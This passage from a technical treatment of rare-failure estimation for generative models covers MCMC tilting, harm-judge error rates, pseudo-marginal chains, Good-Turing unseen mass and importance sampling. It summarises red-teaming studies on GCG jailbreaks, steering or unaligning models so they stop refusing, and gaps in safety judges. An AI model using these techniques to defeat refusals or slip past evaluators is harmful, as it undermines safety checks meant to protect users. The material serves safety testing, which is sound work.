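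An archive from quality-diversity search gives the tester starting points for chains, but no probabilities. To measure the modes in the archive, the tester can run multilevel splitting separately for each, with a score that rises as an output approaches that kind of failure. Every mode then gets the same effort, and each run estimates its own p_k, so the tester can still work out how often users will encounter each mode. In the street-scene example, the symbol mode would need eight levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, whereas in a shared run it would make up only 1% of the failures.

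## The harm score decides what the chain looks for

So far we have assumed that the harm score h is always right. The proof of detailed balance requires only that h be a fixed function of the latent vector. The chain converges to the target defined by h just as reliably when h is inaccurate.

If the judge scores a harmful image 0, the tilt multiplies its prior density by exp(0) = 1. Other images gain weight, which raises the normalising constant Z, so the harmful image's share of the target falls to its prior probability divided by Z. In the street-scene generator with λ = 20, Z is about 486, so a well-mixed chain produces harmful images scored 0 almost 500 times less often than independent sampling does. Under the hard target, the chain never produces them. Both targets also increase the weight of a harmless image scored 1 by the same factor as that of a real failure with the same score.

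### False alarms and a second judge

Suppose real failures have prior probability 10⁻⁶, harmless images wrongly scored 1 have prior probability 10⁻⁴, and everything else scores 0. The share of real failures among the top-scoring samples is

10⁻⁶e^λ / (10⁻⁶e^λ + 10⁻⁴e^λ) = 1/101,

or about 1%, whatever the value of λ. A stronger tilt only produces more top-scoring images, and 99% of them are still false alarms. A perfect estimate of the probability of a score of 1 would be 101 times the true failure rate.

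This judge raises a false alarm on one harmless image in 10,000, so an ordinary validation test on 1,000 harmless images would show no false alarms about 90% of the time.

A second judge that rejects 99% of these false alarms and keeps every real failure raises the share of real failures to about 50%, because the remaining false alarms have probability 10⁻⁶, the same as the real failures. The tester can apply the second judge after the run. Of 1,000 independent draws from the hard target, about 10 are real failures and 990 are false alarms, and the second judge leaves roughly 10 of each for a person to review. The tester can instead count an image as a failure only if both judges flag it. About half of the failures the chain finds are then real, but the failure set is 50 times smaller and harder to find.

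Human labels can also correct the estimate of the failure rate. The tester labels a random sample of the flagged draws and multiplies the probability of a flag by the share of the sample that are real failures. If about 10 of 1,000 labelled draws are real failures, the relative error of that share is around 32%. This doesn't correct for harms that the first judge scores 0, because those draws are not flagged. Taking the higher of two judges' scores recovers some of those harms but also includes both judges' false alarms.

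### How often judges are wrong

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automatic evaluators the same 1,040 text responses. Two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced the responses when attacked with GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. One of the researchers labelled every response and counted 48 real successes. The last column of the table, calculated from the counts, is the share of flagged responses that were real successes. It covers five of the eight evaluators.

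| Evaluator | Successes missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Flagged responses that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes-or-no verdict with stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 83% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% |

OpenAI Moderation's errors follow a pattern. It has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for misinformation. It scores only the response, and on Llama-3 it flagged 34 responses that humans had not labeled harmful. Of these, 32 contained a refusal phrase, and most were responses to requests about making bombs or other weapons. A chain that used this score would not be steered toward many kinds of fake news and would collect refusals that mention bombs.

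Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Under the labelling guideline, instructions for a weapon count even if they wouldn't work, while fake news counts only if it could plausibly cause harm. Llama-3 answered one fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues call their labels one explicit reference rather than ground truth, which is sensible because they had a single annotator. In their review of 76 red-teaming papers, only five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none.

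Even the GPT-4o judge in the first row wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless responses. If that rate held for ordinary outputs, and one in a million was a real failure, false alarms would outnumber the real failures it caught by about 10,000 to 1. The rate on ordinary outputs is probably far lower, because every response in the study answered a harmful request. But it would have to be about 10,000 times lower for the judge to catch as many real failures as it raised false alarms.

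Misses were more common than false alarms in a test on newer models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked its automatic evaluator against human labels on 600 responses from Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The evaluator missed 58 of 246 successful attacks (23.6%) and flagged 8 of 354 failed ones (2.3%). The miss rate was 33% for biological threats and 11% for cyberattacks, so a hard target built on this evaluator would exclude those shares of the failures. These figures follow a second, blind round of labelling that covered only the cases where the evaluator and the first label disagreed. That review could only remove errors from the count, and the miss rate before it was 28.5%.

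*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closer to the situation of a tester with a finished chain, because it collected human labels only for responses that a judge had already flagged. The 6,642 labels cover responses from four open-weight models under several attacks, but the paper's figures for how many were really harmful contradict each other. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than guessing. JailJudge, one of the four, ranked a random harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. These judges would do better on ordinary outputs, which include the easy cases that the first judge filtered out, but a second judge that checks a chain's failures is also given only filtered cases.

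The same study found that much of the measured success of some attacks came from false alarms. Best-of-N sampling generates up to 10,000 responses and keeps the one that a judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correcting for false alarms and the lowest after. A tilted chain also selects for high scores, so it probably has the same weakness.

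Image judges have large gaps too. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety checkers with human labels on 400 generated images, and the checkers matched the labels on 59%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked at images whose harm lies in what people can do with them, such as a forged record or a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe medication advice. Five dedicated safety detectors, given only the image, caught between 1.6% and 44% of 500 harmful images. A chain guided by the weakest detector would barely tilt toward this class of harm.

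Zhu and colleagues raised the figure to 90.8% by having GPT-5.4 check separately for relevant content, substantial harm and visual features that support the harm. These checks use the same list of harmful functions as the benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller for harms outside the list. The method raised no false alarms on 200 harmless images, but by the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, 150 times the rate in the worked example.

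### Judges that make the same mistakes

The second judge in the worked example helped because it rejected nearly all of the first judge's false alarms. A low false-alarm rate on ordinary images doesn't guarantee this, since both judges may be wrong about the same images.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far nine language models from seven model families shared their errors. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

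k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Majority voting beat the best single judge on only one dataset, by a negligible amount.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Choosing judges from different model families, or with different prompts or training seeds, didn't remove the errors they shared.

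These correlations come from language inference and preference tasks and may differ for harm. But suppose both judges in the worked example raise false alarms with probability 10⁻⁴, and their false alarms have a correlation of 0.39. For events this rare, the correlation is almost equal to the probability that the second judge repeats a given false alarm of the first. The second judge then rejects only 61% of the first judge's false alarms, and the share of real failures rises from 1% to 2.5% instead of 50%. To find out whether a second judge is worth using, the tester should measure its error rate on the first judge's false alarms.

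### When the score is random

The same latent vector can also score differently when the tester evaluates it again, because if the generator makes prompts or street scenes for another system, that system may respond differently each time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed, the label changed for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. At a temperature of 1, changing only the seed altered the label for 12.6% to 23.6%. Part of this variation comes from the judge.

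A tester who controls the system's random numbers can add them to z, which makes the score a fixed function again. Using one seed for the whole run also gives a fixed score, but the chain then looks for inputs that fail with that seed. Kaji and Ročková (2021), in *Metropolis-Hastings via Classification*, describe a similar choice for chains that estimate their acceptance ratio from simulated data. Fixing the random numbers for the whole run can bias the samples, while drawing new ones can remove the bias but adds variance.

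A tester often can't control a hosted system's random numbers, so the same input can get different harm scores H. The target must then specify one of two natural ways to tilt towards high scores. One uses the average score, exp(λE[H]), and the other averages the tilt itself, E[exp(λH)]. Suppose an input causes a failure in 1% of answers, with H equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For λ = ln 1000, the first tilt is 1.07 and the second is 10.99. The first gives little extra weight to inputs that fail only occasionally, so the second usually suits a search for rare failures better. The second also gives the same distribution over inputs as treating the system's random numbers as extra coordinates of z.

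### Pseudo-marginal Metropolis-Hastings

A chain can sample exactly from either target without computing the value of the tilt. *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations* (Andrieu and Roberts, 2009) developed the general theory of such chains from a method that Mark Beaumont introduced in genetics. Let T(z) be the tilt the tester wants, and let W be a random estimate of it that is never negative and has mean T(z). The chain stores the current vector z and its estimate w.

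1. Propose z′ as usual.
2. Draw an estimate w′ for z′.
3. Accept with probability min{1, [p(z′) w′ q(z|z′)] / [p(z) w q(z′|z)]}.
4. After an acceptance, store z′ and w′. After a rejection, keep both z and the old w.

To see why this is exact, treat the pair (z, w) as the state. Let g(w|z) be the probability density of drawing the estimate w at z, and take

π(z, w) ∝ p(z) g(w|z) w

as the target for pairs. Averaging over w replaces the last two factors with the mean of the estimate, which leaves p(z)T(z), the target the tester wants. The proposal for pairs has density q(z′|z) g(w′|z′). In the Metropolis-Hastings ratio, every g factor appears once above and once below the line, so they all cancel and leave the rule in step 3. The algorithm is therefore an ordinary Metropolis-Hastings chain on pairs, and it satisfies detailed balance exactly. With a pCN proposal, the acceptance probability is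 just min{1, w′/w}.

For the target with tilt E[exp(λH)], one evaluation is enough for an unbiased estimate, W = exp(λH). The average-score tilt is harder to estimate. Averaging n scores and then taking the exponential gives an estimate whose mean is too high whenever the score varies, by Jensen's inequality. For an input that fails in half of all answers, again with λ = ln 1000, the correct tilt is √1000, or 31.6. The mean of this estimate is about 500 with one evaluation, 57 with ten and 34 with a hundred. The estimate has no such bias for an input that always scores 0.5, so a chain that uses it gives extra weight to inputs whose scores vary between answers.

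The Poisson estimator removes the bias by making the number of evaluations random. *Analysing symbolic data by pseudo-marginal methods* (2024) gives its general form, which includes a constant that the tester can choose. One convenient choice gives

W = (1 + λH₁/μ) × (1 + λH₂/μ) × … × (1 + λH_K/μ),

where K is a Poisson random number with mean μ and each H is a fresh score for the same input. If K is 0, W is 1. The mean of W is exp(μ(1 + λE[H]/μ − 1)) = exp(λE[H]), as required.

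This estimate is exact for an input that always scores 0, but it can be very noisy for failures. For an input that always scores 1, its relative variance is exp(λ²/μ) − 1. With λ = ln 1000, the relative variance is about 900 when the estimate uses seven evaluations on average, and 1.7 when it uses 48. This gives a tester with a limited budget another reason to prefer the target that needs only one evaluation.

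The estimate is never negative because harm scores lie between 0 and 1. *On nonnegative unbiased estimators* (Jacob and Thiery, 2013) proves that no general method can turn unbiased estimates of a quantity into nonnegative unbiased estimates of its exponential when the original estimates may take any real value. A tester who uses a judge's raw, unbounded output instead of the harm score can therefore lose the guarantee.

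### Redrawing the current score

Evaluating the current input again at every step keeps one lucky answer from counting for too long, but it breaks the proof because w is then no longer part of the state. Suppose two inputs, one steady and one erratic, have equal prior probability. The steady input always scores 0.347, which gives a tilt of 10.99. The erratic input fails in 1% of answers, so its tilt is 1,000 for those answers and 1 for the rest, which also averages 10.99. The target E[exp(λH)] therefore gives each input half of the probability. If the chain redraws both scores at each step, it accepts 10% of proposed moves from the steady input to the erratic one and 99% of moves back. The erratic input's long-run share is then 9%, so the chain undersamples the occasional failures that the tester chose this target to find.

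Medina-Aguayo, Lee and Roberts (2015) show in *Stability of Noisy Metropolis-Hastings* that a redrawing chain may have no stationary distribution, even if the exact chain converges quickly. Under further conditions, its long-run distribution approaches the correct one as each estimate averages more evaluations. *Bayesian inference from time series of allele frequency data using exact simulation* (2025), which uses the Poisson estimator in a pseudo-marginal chain, also warns against redrawing.

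Testers are tempted to redraw because the exact chain can get stuck. If the erratic input draws a tilt of 1,000, the chain accepts only about 1.1% of proposed moves to similar inputs, so it stays put for about 90 steps. These repeats are correct, since they give the failing answer its proper weight, but they slow the search. *Bring the noise* (2025) reports the same difficulty in particle physics, where the estimates came from simulated collisions. The exact method became extremely noisy and inefficient with too few simulations per step, but with enough of them it took about as much computation as a biased alternative.

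### Proxy scores

If the judge's score is too flat to guide a chain, the tester can use a smoother proxy, such as an image's similarity to known failures. The chain then samples from the proxy's target. If the tester wanted the score h and used g, each latent vector's weight changes by a factor proportional to

exp(λ[g(z) − h(z)]).

Kaji and Ročková derive the same kind of factor for the errors of a learned classifier used in the acceptance ratio. With λ = ln 10⁶, a proxy score that is 0.1 too high multiplies the weight by about four.

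A poor proxy can misdirect the whole search. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a prompt writer to make GPT-3 produce false statements. When they rewarded it with a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims, the prompt writer learned to write toxic nonsense, which the classifier reliably scored as false. They then had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither. Rewarding with a classifier trained on these labels produced prompts about US politics, and GPT-3's answers were on topics common in misinformation. The comparison is mostly qualitative, but it supports training a proxy on outputs of the system under test and including a label for outputs that don't fit the question.

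A final check with the real judge or a person removes the proxy's false alarms, which is enough if the tester only wants confirmed failures. But the proportions among those failures still differ from normal use unless the proxy gives them all the same score. Weighting each confirmed failure by exp(−λg(z)) corrects this, as with the ordinary tilt.

Reweighting works only if the proxy gives every failure mode a reasonable share of the samples. Suppose two modes are equally common in normal use, but the proxy scores one at 1 and the other at 0.3. With λ = ln 10⁶, the second mode appears about 16,000 times less often. Ten thousand independent draws from the confirmed failures would miss it 53% of the time, and reweighting can't recover a mode with no samples. A single draw from that mode would outweigh all the others combined. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, would then fall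 from 10,000 to less than three, which would alert the tester to the problem. If the draws missed the mode entirely, the effective sample size would stay at 10,000 and the tester would get no warning from it.

The tester can avoid reweighting by using the proxy only to screen proposals before the real judge scores them, as in the delayed acceptance described earlier. The chain then still samples from the target defined by the real judge's score. Screening reduces calls to the real judge, but it can't raise the acceptance rate above that of the ordinary rule, so it doesn't guide the chain toward failures across regions where the real judge's score is flat.

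## What a finished run allows a tester to claim

A finished run gives the tester a list of latent vectors with their outputs and scores. The table lists the claims a tester might base on these results, from weakest to strongest. Stationarity means that the stated target is the chain's stationary distribution.

| Claim | Stationarity | Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| This failure exists | Not needed | Not needed |
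| Failures have this total probability | Needed | Needed between harmless outputs and the larger failure modes |
| The modes occur in these proportions | Needed | Needed between all the modes |
| No other mode exists | Not enough | Not enough |

Anyone with the latent vector and the same version of the generator can reproduce the image and look at it. That proves the failure exists, even if the acceptance rule had a bug or the chain ran for only ten steps. Similarly, a tester can claim that the run found two of the three listed modes with one confirmed example of each of the two. If the system under test is nondeterministic, the same input may not fail again, so the tester should also save the output and the random seed.

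The total probability is easier to estimate than the proportions because most of it comes from the larger modes. If a run on the street-scene generator missed the hateful symbols, its estimate of the total would be only 1% too low, but its estimate of the symbols' share would be zero.

### Undoing the tilt

The chain samples from π, but the tester wants P(F), the probability of a failure under the latent prior. Writing h for h(G(z)), the target density is p(z) exp(λh)/Z, so a weight of exp(−λh) on each sample cancels the tilt:

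E_π[exp(−λh) 1_F] = ∫ [p(z) exp(λh)/Z] exp(−λh) 1_F dz = P(F)/Z,

where 1_F is 1 inside the failure set and 0 outside. With the whole latent space in place of F, the same calculation gives E_π[exp(−λh)] = 1/Z. Dividing the first result by the second removes Z:

P(F) = E_π[exp(−λh) 1_F] / E_π[exp(−λh)].

In the three-state example, A contributes 0.179 to the denominator, B contributes 0.622/31.6 = 0.0197, and C contributes 0.199/1,000 = 0.000199, for a sum of 0.199. C is the only failure, so the estimate is 0.000199/0.199 = 0.001, which is C's prior probability.

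In practice the tester replaces both expectations with averages over the run. The denominator depends almost entirely on harmless outputs (A alone supplies 90% of it here), and a strongly tilted chain rarely visits them. Suppose again that failures in the street-scene generator score 1 and everything else scores 0. With λ = 20, harmless images have only 0.2% of the target's probability. A thousand independent draws from the target would contain about two harmless images on average, and 13% of the time they would contain none. When there are none, every weight is e⁻²⁰ and the estimate of P(F) is exactly 1. With λ = 30, this would happen almost every time.

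For a score with only two values, n independent draws from the target give a relative error of about

1/√(nq(1 − q)),

where q is the failures' share of the target. The error is smallest when q is one half. With λ = ln 10⁶, a thousand draws give an error of 6.3%. The error is about 70% with λ = 20 and about 100% with λ = ln 1000. To choose the best tilt in advance, the tester would have to know P(F) already.

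### Combining several tilts

Running chains at several strengths means the tester doesn't have to guess the best one beforehand. The weak tilts supply harmless outputs and the strong ones supply failures. The tester can pool all the samples with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), as Dorman and colleagues did. If the tester splits the thousand draws equally between λ = 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, the relative error is about 16%. Nearly all of the information comes from λ = 15, where failures make up 77% of the target.

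With a graded score, the intermediate tilts also connect the extremes. The normalising constants of neighbouring targets satisfy

Z_{k+1}/Z_k = E_{π_k}[exp((λ_{k+1} − λ_k)h)],

and Z is 1 when λ is 0, so multiplying these ratios gives every constant. Each ratio is easy to estimate if the two targets produce overlapping ranges of scores. MBAR estimates all the constants together instead of one ratio at a time, which makes better use of the samples. It assumes that the samples at each strength follow their target, so it can't recover a mode that the chains missed at every strength.

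Dorman and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling whole chains rather than individual states, because the states within a chain are correlated. They drew 100 resamples, repeated the entire analysis on each, including removing warm-up samples and checking convergence, and based the intervals on the spread of the results.

### A run that finds nothing

Suppose a chain with λ = ln 10⁶ runs for 100,000 steps and finds no failure. If a tester treated the steps as independent draws from the target, the rule of three would bound the failures' share of the target at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Undoing the tilt would divide this by a million, giving a bound on P(F) of 3 × 10⁻¹¹. In the street-scene generator, P(F) is actually 10⁻⁶, about 33,000 times higher. A chain with a flat score has at most a 10% chance of finding a failure in that many steps, so the tester would get this false bound at least 90%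 of the time.

The calculation fails because it assumes that the chain has reached its target, half of which consists of failures. For a chain that starts from its target, the earlier bound on missing a region, (1 − γπ(F))ⁿ, limits π(F) to roughly 3/(γn), where γ is the spectral gap. With a gap of 0.001 and 100,000 steps, the limit is 3% rather than 0.003%. But testers rarely know the gap or have a draw from the target to start from, and without them, a run that finds no failures gives no numerical bound on P(F). With no failures, 100,000 independent draws from the latent prior would have bounded P(F) by 3 × 10⁻⁵.

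### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average as precisely as the chain's correlated ones. If a quantity has correlation ρ_t between steps that are t apart, the variance of its average over n steps is about 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …) times what it would be for independent draws. The effective sample size is therefore

n_eff = n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)).

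If the correlation shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step, 10,000 steps are worth 526 independent draws.

The effective sample size depends on which quantity the tester monitors. In the earlier example of two modes and a barrier, the harm score may lose its correlation with earlier values within a few dozen steps, while the chain hardly ever changes mode. The chain leaves mode L with probability at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ per step, so for estimating the share of each mode, 10,000 steps are equivalent to at most 0.02 independent draws. The tester can't find this out from a run that never left L, because the record shows the same mode 10,000 times and there is no variation from which to calculate a correlation. The software will still report a large effective sample size for the harm score, based entirely on movement inside L.

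Reweighted samples lose further precision if their weights are uneven. The formula (Σw)²/Σw² from the discussion of proxy scores measures this loss, but it too cannot detect regions the chain never visited.

### Estimating the probability of unseen modes

The Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the probability that the next draw belongs to a category not seen in any earlier draw. This probability is called the unseen or missing mass. The estimate is the number of categories seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If ten categories each appear once in 1,000 independent draws, the estimated unseen mass is 1%.

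*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the formula as a leave-one-out test. The test sets one draw aside and checks whether its category appears among the other 999. If it doesn't, the draw counts as a discovery. Repeating this for every draw gives ten discoveries in 1,000 tries.

The count of ten is random, so the 1% is uncertain by at least 0.3 percentage points. The 1% is also the combined probability of all the missing modes, and there could be one or thousands of them. An estimate of zero doesn't prove the list is complete, since a rare mode may be missing from every draw.

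The unseen mass refers to the distribution that produced the draws. If the tester drew from the hard target, 1% of failures belong to unseen modes. With P(F) = 10⁻⁶, users would encounter those modes at a rate of 10⁻⁸. For a tilted target, let U be the unseen part of the failure set. Every score in U is at least τ, so

P(U) ≤ Z exp(−λτ) π(U).

With λ = ln 10⁶, Z = 2, τ = 0.9 and an unseen mass of 1%, the limit is 8 × 10⁻⁸. Harmful images that the judge scores below τ are not in F, so neither figure includes them.

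The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a category. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which uses Good-Turing estimation to assess how well data cover the conditions a machine-learning system meets in deployment, treats this definition as a key step. With finer categories, more of them are usually seen only once, which raises the estimated unseen mass for the same data.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest a practical definition of a new failure as one that the developer's existing fixes would not address. They are mainly concerned that developers repeatedly check the estimated probability of a new failure and stop when it looks low enough, which makes an ordinary confidence bound too optimistic. Their bound holds at all steps simultaneously, so it remains valid whenever the developer stops.

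It works like a series of bets. For each candidate value u of the unseen mass, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every test by

1 + b(u − x),

where b is the size of the bet and x is 1 if the test revealed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. If the true unseen mass is at least u, the stake doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Once it reaches 20, the tester can reject u. With b = 1 and u = 0.01, this takes about 300 tests in a row without a new failure, which matches the rule of three. Discoveries early in testing would ruin a gambler who started at the first test, so the method spreads the stake over all possible starting times. That makes the bound somewhat slower to fall.

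On records of real coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks, and tighter even than an uncorrected one, which is valid only at one preset time. The basic version requires inputs drawn independently from the deployment distribution, but Li, Hays and colleagues extend it to other input distributions and to imperfect automatic judges.

### Good-Turing estimation on a chain

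A Metropolis-Hastings chain violates the independence assumption in a particularly harmful way because it records its current state again after every rejection. Pananjady and colleagues analyse a simple chain that usually stays where it is and occasionally jumps to a fresh draw from its target. Suppose it jumps at 1% of steps and its target is uniform over a million categories. In 10,000 steps it visits about 100 categories, so the true unseen mass is about 99.99%. But the Good-Turing estimate is only about 0.01%, because the chain rarely jumps away after a single step and so only about one category appears exactly once.

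To decide whether a step would have been a discovery, their corrected estimator ignores a window of neighbouring steps and looks for the same category in the rest of the run. If the window is longer than the mixing time T, the mean squared error for a run of n steps is of order T/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no estimator can do much better in general. With a mixing time of 1,000 and a run of 100,000 steps, this suggests a typical error of around ten percentage points, far too large to confirm an unseen mass of 1%.

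The tester also has to know the mixing time to choose the window. If the chain has stayed in one mode, the mixing time may be longer than the run, and then no window is long enough. The tester could instead run many separate chains and apply the ordinary estimator to their final states, but each chain would have to be long enough to mix.

### The same estimate in software testing

Software testers use Good-Turing estimation in fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Marcel Böhme introduced this use in *STADS* (2018), which treats the pieces of code that an input reaches as species. The probability that the next input reaches new code is an upper limit on the probability that it exposes a new bug. The limit applies only to bugs within the fuzzer's search space, much as a latent-space chain can find only failures that its generator can produce.

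In fuzzing, the estimator tends to be too high because a single input can reach many new pieces of code at once, and the formula counts each piece separately. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives a hypothetical program in which the hundredth input reaches about a thousand new pieces. The estimated probability jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Counting the inputs that reached something unique, instead of the unique pieces, gives 0.03. In tests on eight real programs, a tester deciding when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time with the older estimate as with the new one. An overestimate wastes a software tester's time, but an underestimate from a Metropolis-Hastings chain could lead to the release of an unsafe generator.

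Many fuzzers also learn from earlier inputs, which raises the chance of finding a given bug as the run continues. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this effect adaptive bias and develops separate estimators for it. A chain whose tilt increases during the run has a similar problem, because its early and late samples come from different distributions.

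### Estimating the probability without a chain

A tester who mainly wants P(F) can avoid the mixing problem by drawing independent samples from a substitute distribution q that makes failures more common. (The literature also calls q a proposal, but it is unrelated to the chain's proposal.) If the tester can calculate both probabilities for each output x, then

P(F) = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) 1_F].

This is importance sampling. It has no unknown Z, and the estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every failure that p can. But if q produces some failure far more rarely than p does, most runs miss it and give an estimate that is too low. The few runs that find it give it a very large weight.

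The methods below all sample text. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues build the substitute by steering the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse. To keep the weights from varying too much, they mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's and return to the original model after some number of tokens. They choose these settings using a tenth of the questions.

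One study tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful questions without jailbreaks, and compared estimates from 1,000 steered samples per question with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Steering needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. The comparison excluded questions for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence of accuracy when the probability of a harmful answer is below 10⁻⁴. The method requires access to the model's weights.

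Their other results show that an estimate for one prompt may not hold for a paraphrase of it. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the probability was 0.28 for the most harmful of 25 ordinary paraphrases. Likewise, the P(F) from a latent-space run with a fixed prompt applies only to that prompt.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the substitute instead. Iterative unalignment adjusts a model's weights to increase a smooth quantity that stands in for the event. A penalty for moving away from the original model grows when the importance weights become too uneven. After training, fresh samples and their exact importance weights give the estimate.

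Most of their events were the appearance of one chosen token, which let them calculate reliable reference values down to 10⁻⁹ without waiting for the token to appear. In each ordinary sample, they added up the probabilities that the model gave the token at every position before its first appearance. The average of these sums equals the probability of the event.

For 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 samples put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference. Independent sampling would need 92 million. Even with training included, the method reduced computation about 950-fold. Training isn't worthwhile for common events. When the event was three common words in a given order, with probability 0.0026, the method took about 59 times as much computation as independent sampling. A single token is also a convenient event to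 train towards because the model gives its probability at every position, while harmful meaning has no equally direct signal.

The same study ran the chain of Dorman and colleagues on these token events, using 1.38 times the computation of one iterative unalignment estimate. The chain found no events with a probability below about 10⁻⁵. Judging by the study's compute figures, the same amount of computation would have produced roughly 100,000 ordinary completions, in which an event of that probability would appear about once. The chain therefore showed no clear advantage over independent sampling on these events. Dorman and colleagues used about 8 million completions in their own experiment, so a longer run might have done better.

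Pernice and Aranguri use an estimate that is not guaranteed to be right on average. They blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses, and measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of these rates and extend it to estimate the original model's rate. With up to 30 times fewer samples, the method matched independent sampling at separating prompts that succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts from prompts that never do. This tests how well the method ranks prompts, not how accurate its probabilities are. The straight line is also only an observed pattern.

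### Weighted ensemble sampling and a wider definition of harm

Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble method doesn't need a substitute model. It generates many texts in parallel and pauses at fixed points. At each pause it sorts the unfinished texts into groups, copies texts in sparse groups, drops texts from crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The final weights of the harmful texts add up to an unbiased estimate of P(F), however the texts are grouped.

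The grouping does affect the precision. Liu and colleagues first grouped unfinished stories by toxicity score, which made the method only 0.38 times as efficient as independent sampling. The first few words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic. Grouping by the model's activations early on and by the score later made it about 2.2 times as efficient. Even then, estimates from single runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation of about 155% of their mean. On Llama-3.1-8B, a disinformation request had a 2.6% chance of a harmful answer, and estimates from 1,024 samples varied by about 20%. The formula for independent sampling gives 19% for the same number of ordinary samples.

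The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the run. Liu and colleagues set up each method to find stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The table gives the error relative to about a million ordinary samples. Twisted SMC learns to guide unfinished texts towards the event, and the weighted ensemble column covers four ways of grouping.

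| Threshold | Reference probability | Twisted SMC | Steered substitute | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5% | 3.2% | 0.6–14.4% |
| 4.5 | 6.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 16.0% | 20.2% | 0.7–5.5% |
| 4 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 37.3% | 36.1% | 0.8–3.5% |
| 3 | 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ | 60.9% | 58.1% | 1.2–14.1% |

The first reference value is based on about 46 toxic stories, so the differences in the top row mean little. The errors of around 60% in the bottom row are far larger than the noise. A substitute tuned to the original definition rarely produces the stories that the wider definition adds, while the weighted ensemble always generates text from the original model.

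A chain on the hard target would fail this test because it never leaves the original failure set. A tilted chain also visits other outputs, so the tester can apply the reweighting formula to its stored samples with the new F and the old weights exp(−λh). The result will be noisy if the old judge gave the newly included harms low scores.

### Forecasting from a small test

A developer can't tell from estimates for individual prompts how bad the worst prompt among millions will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from a small test by measuring, for each test prompt, the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Under an assumption from extreme value theory, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, once n is large.

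For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁹ of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6, so it should shrink by a third again to 4 for one prompt in 10,000, and then to about 2.7 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about once in 500 attempts, although a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have shown nothing.

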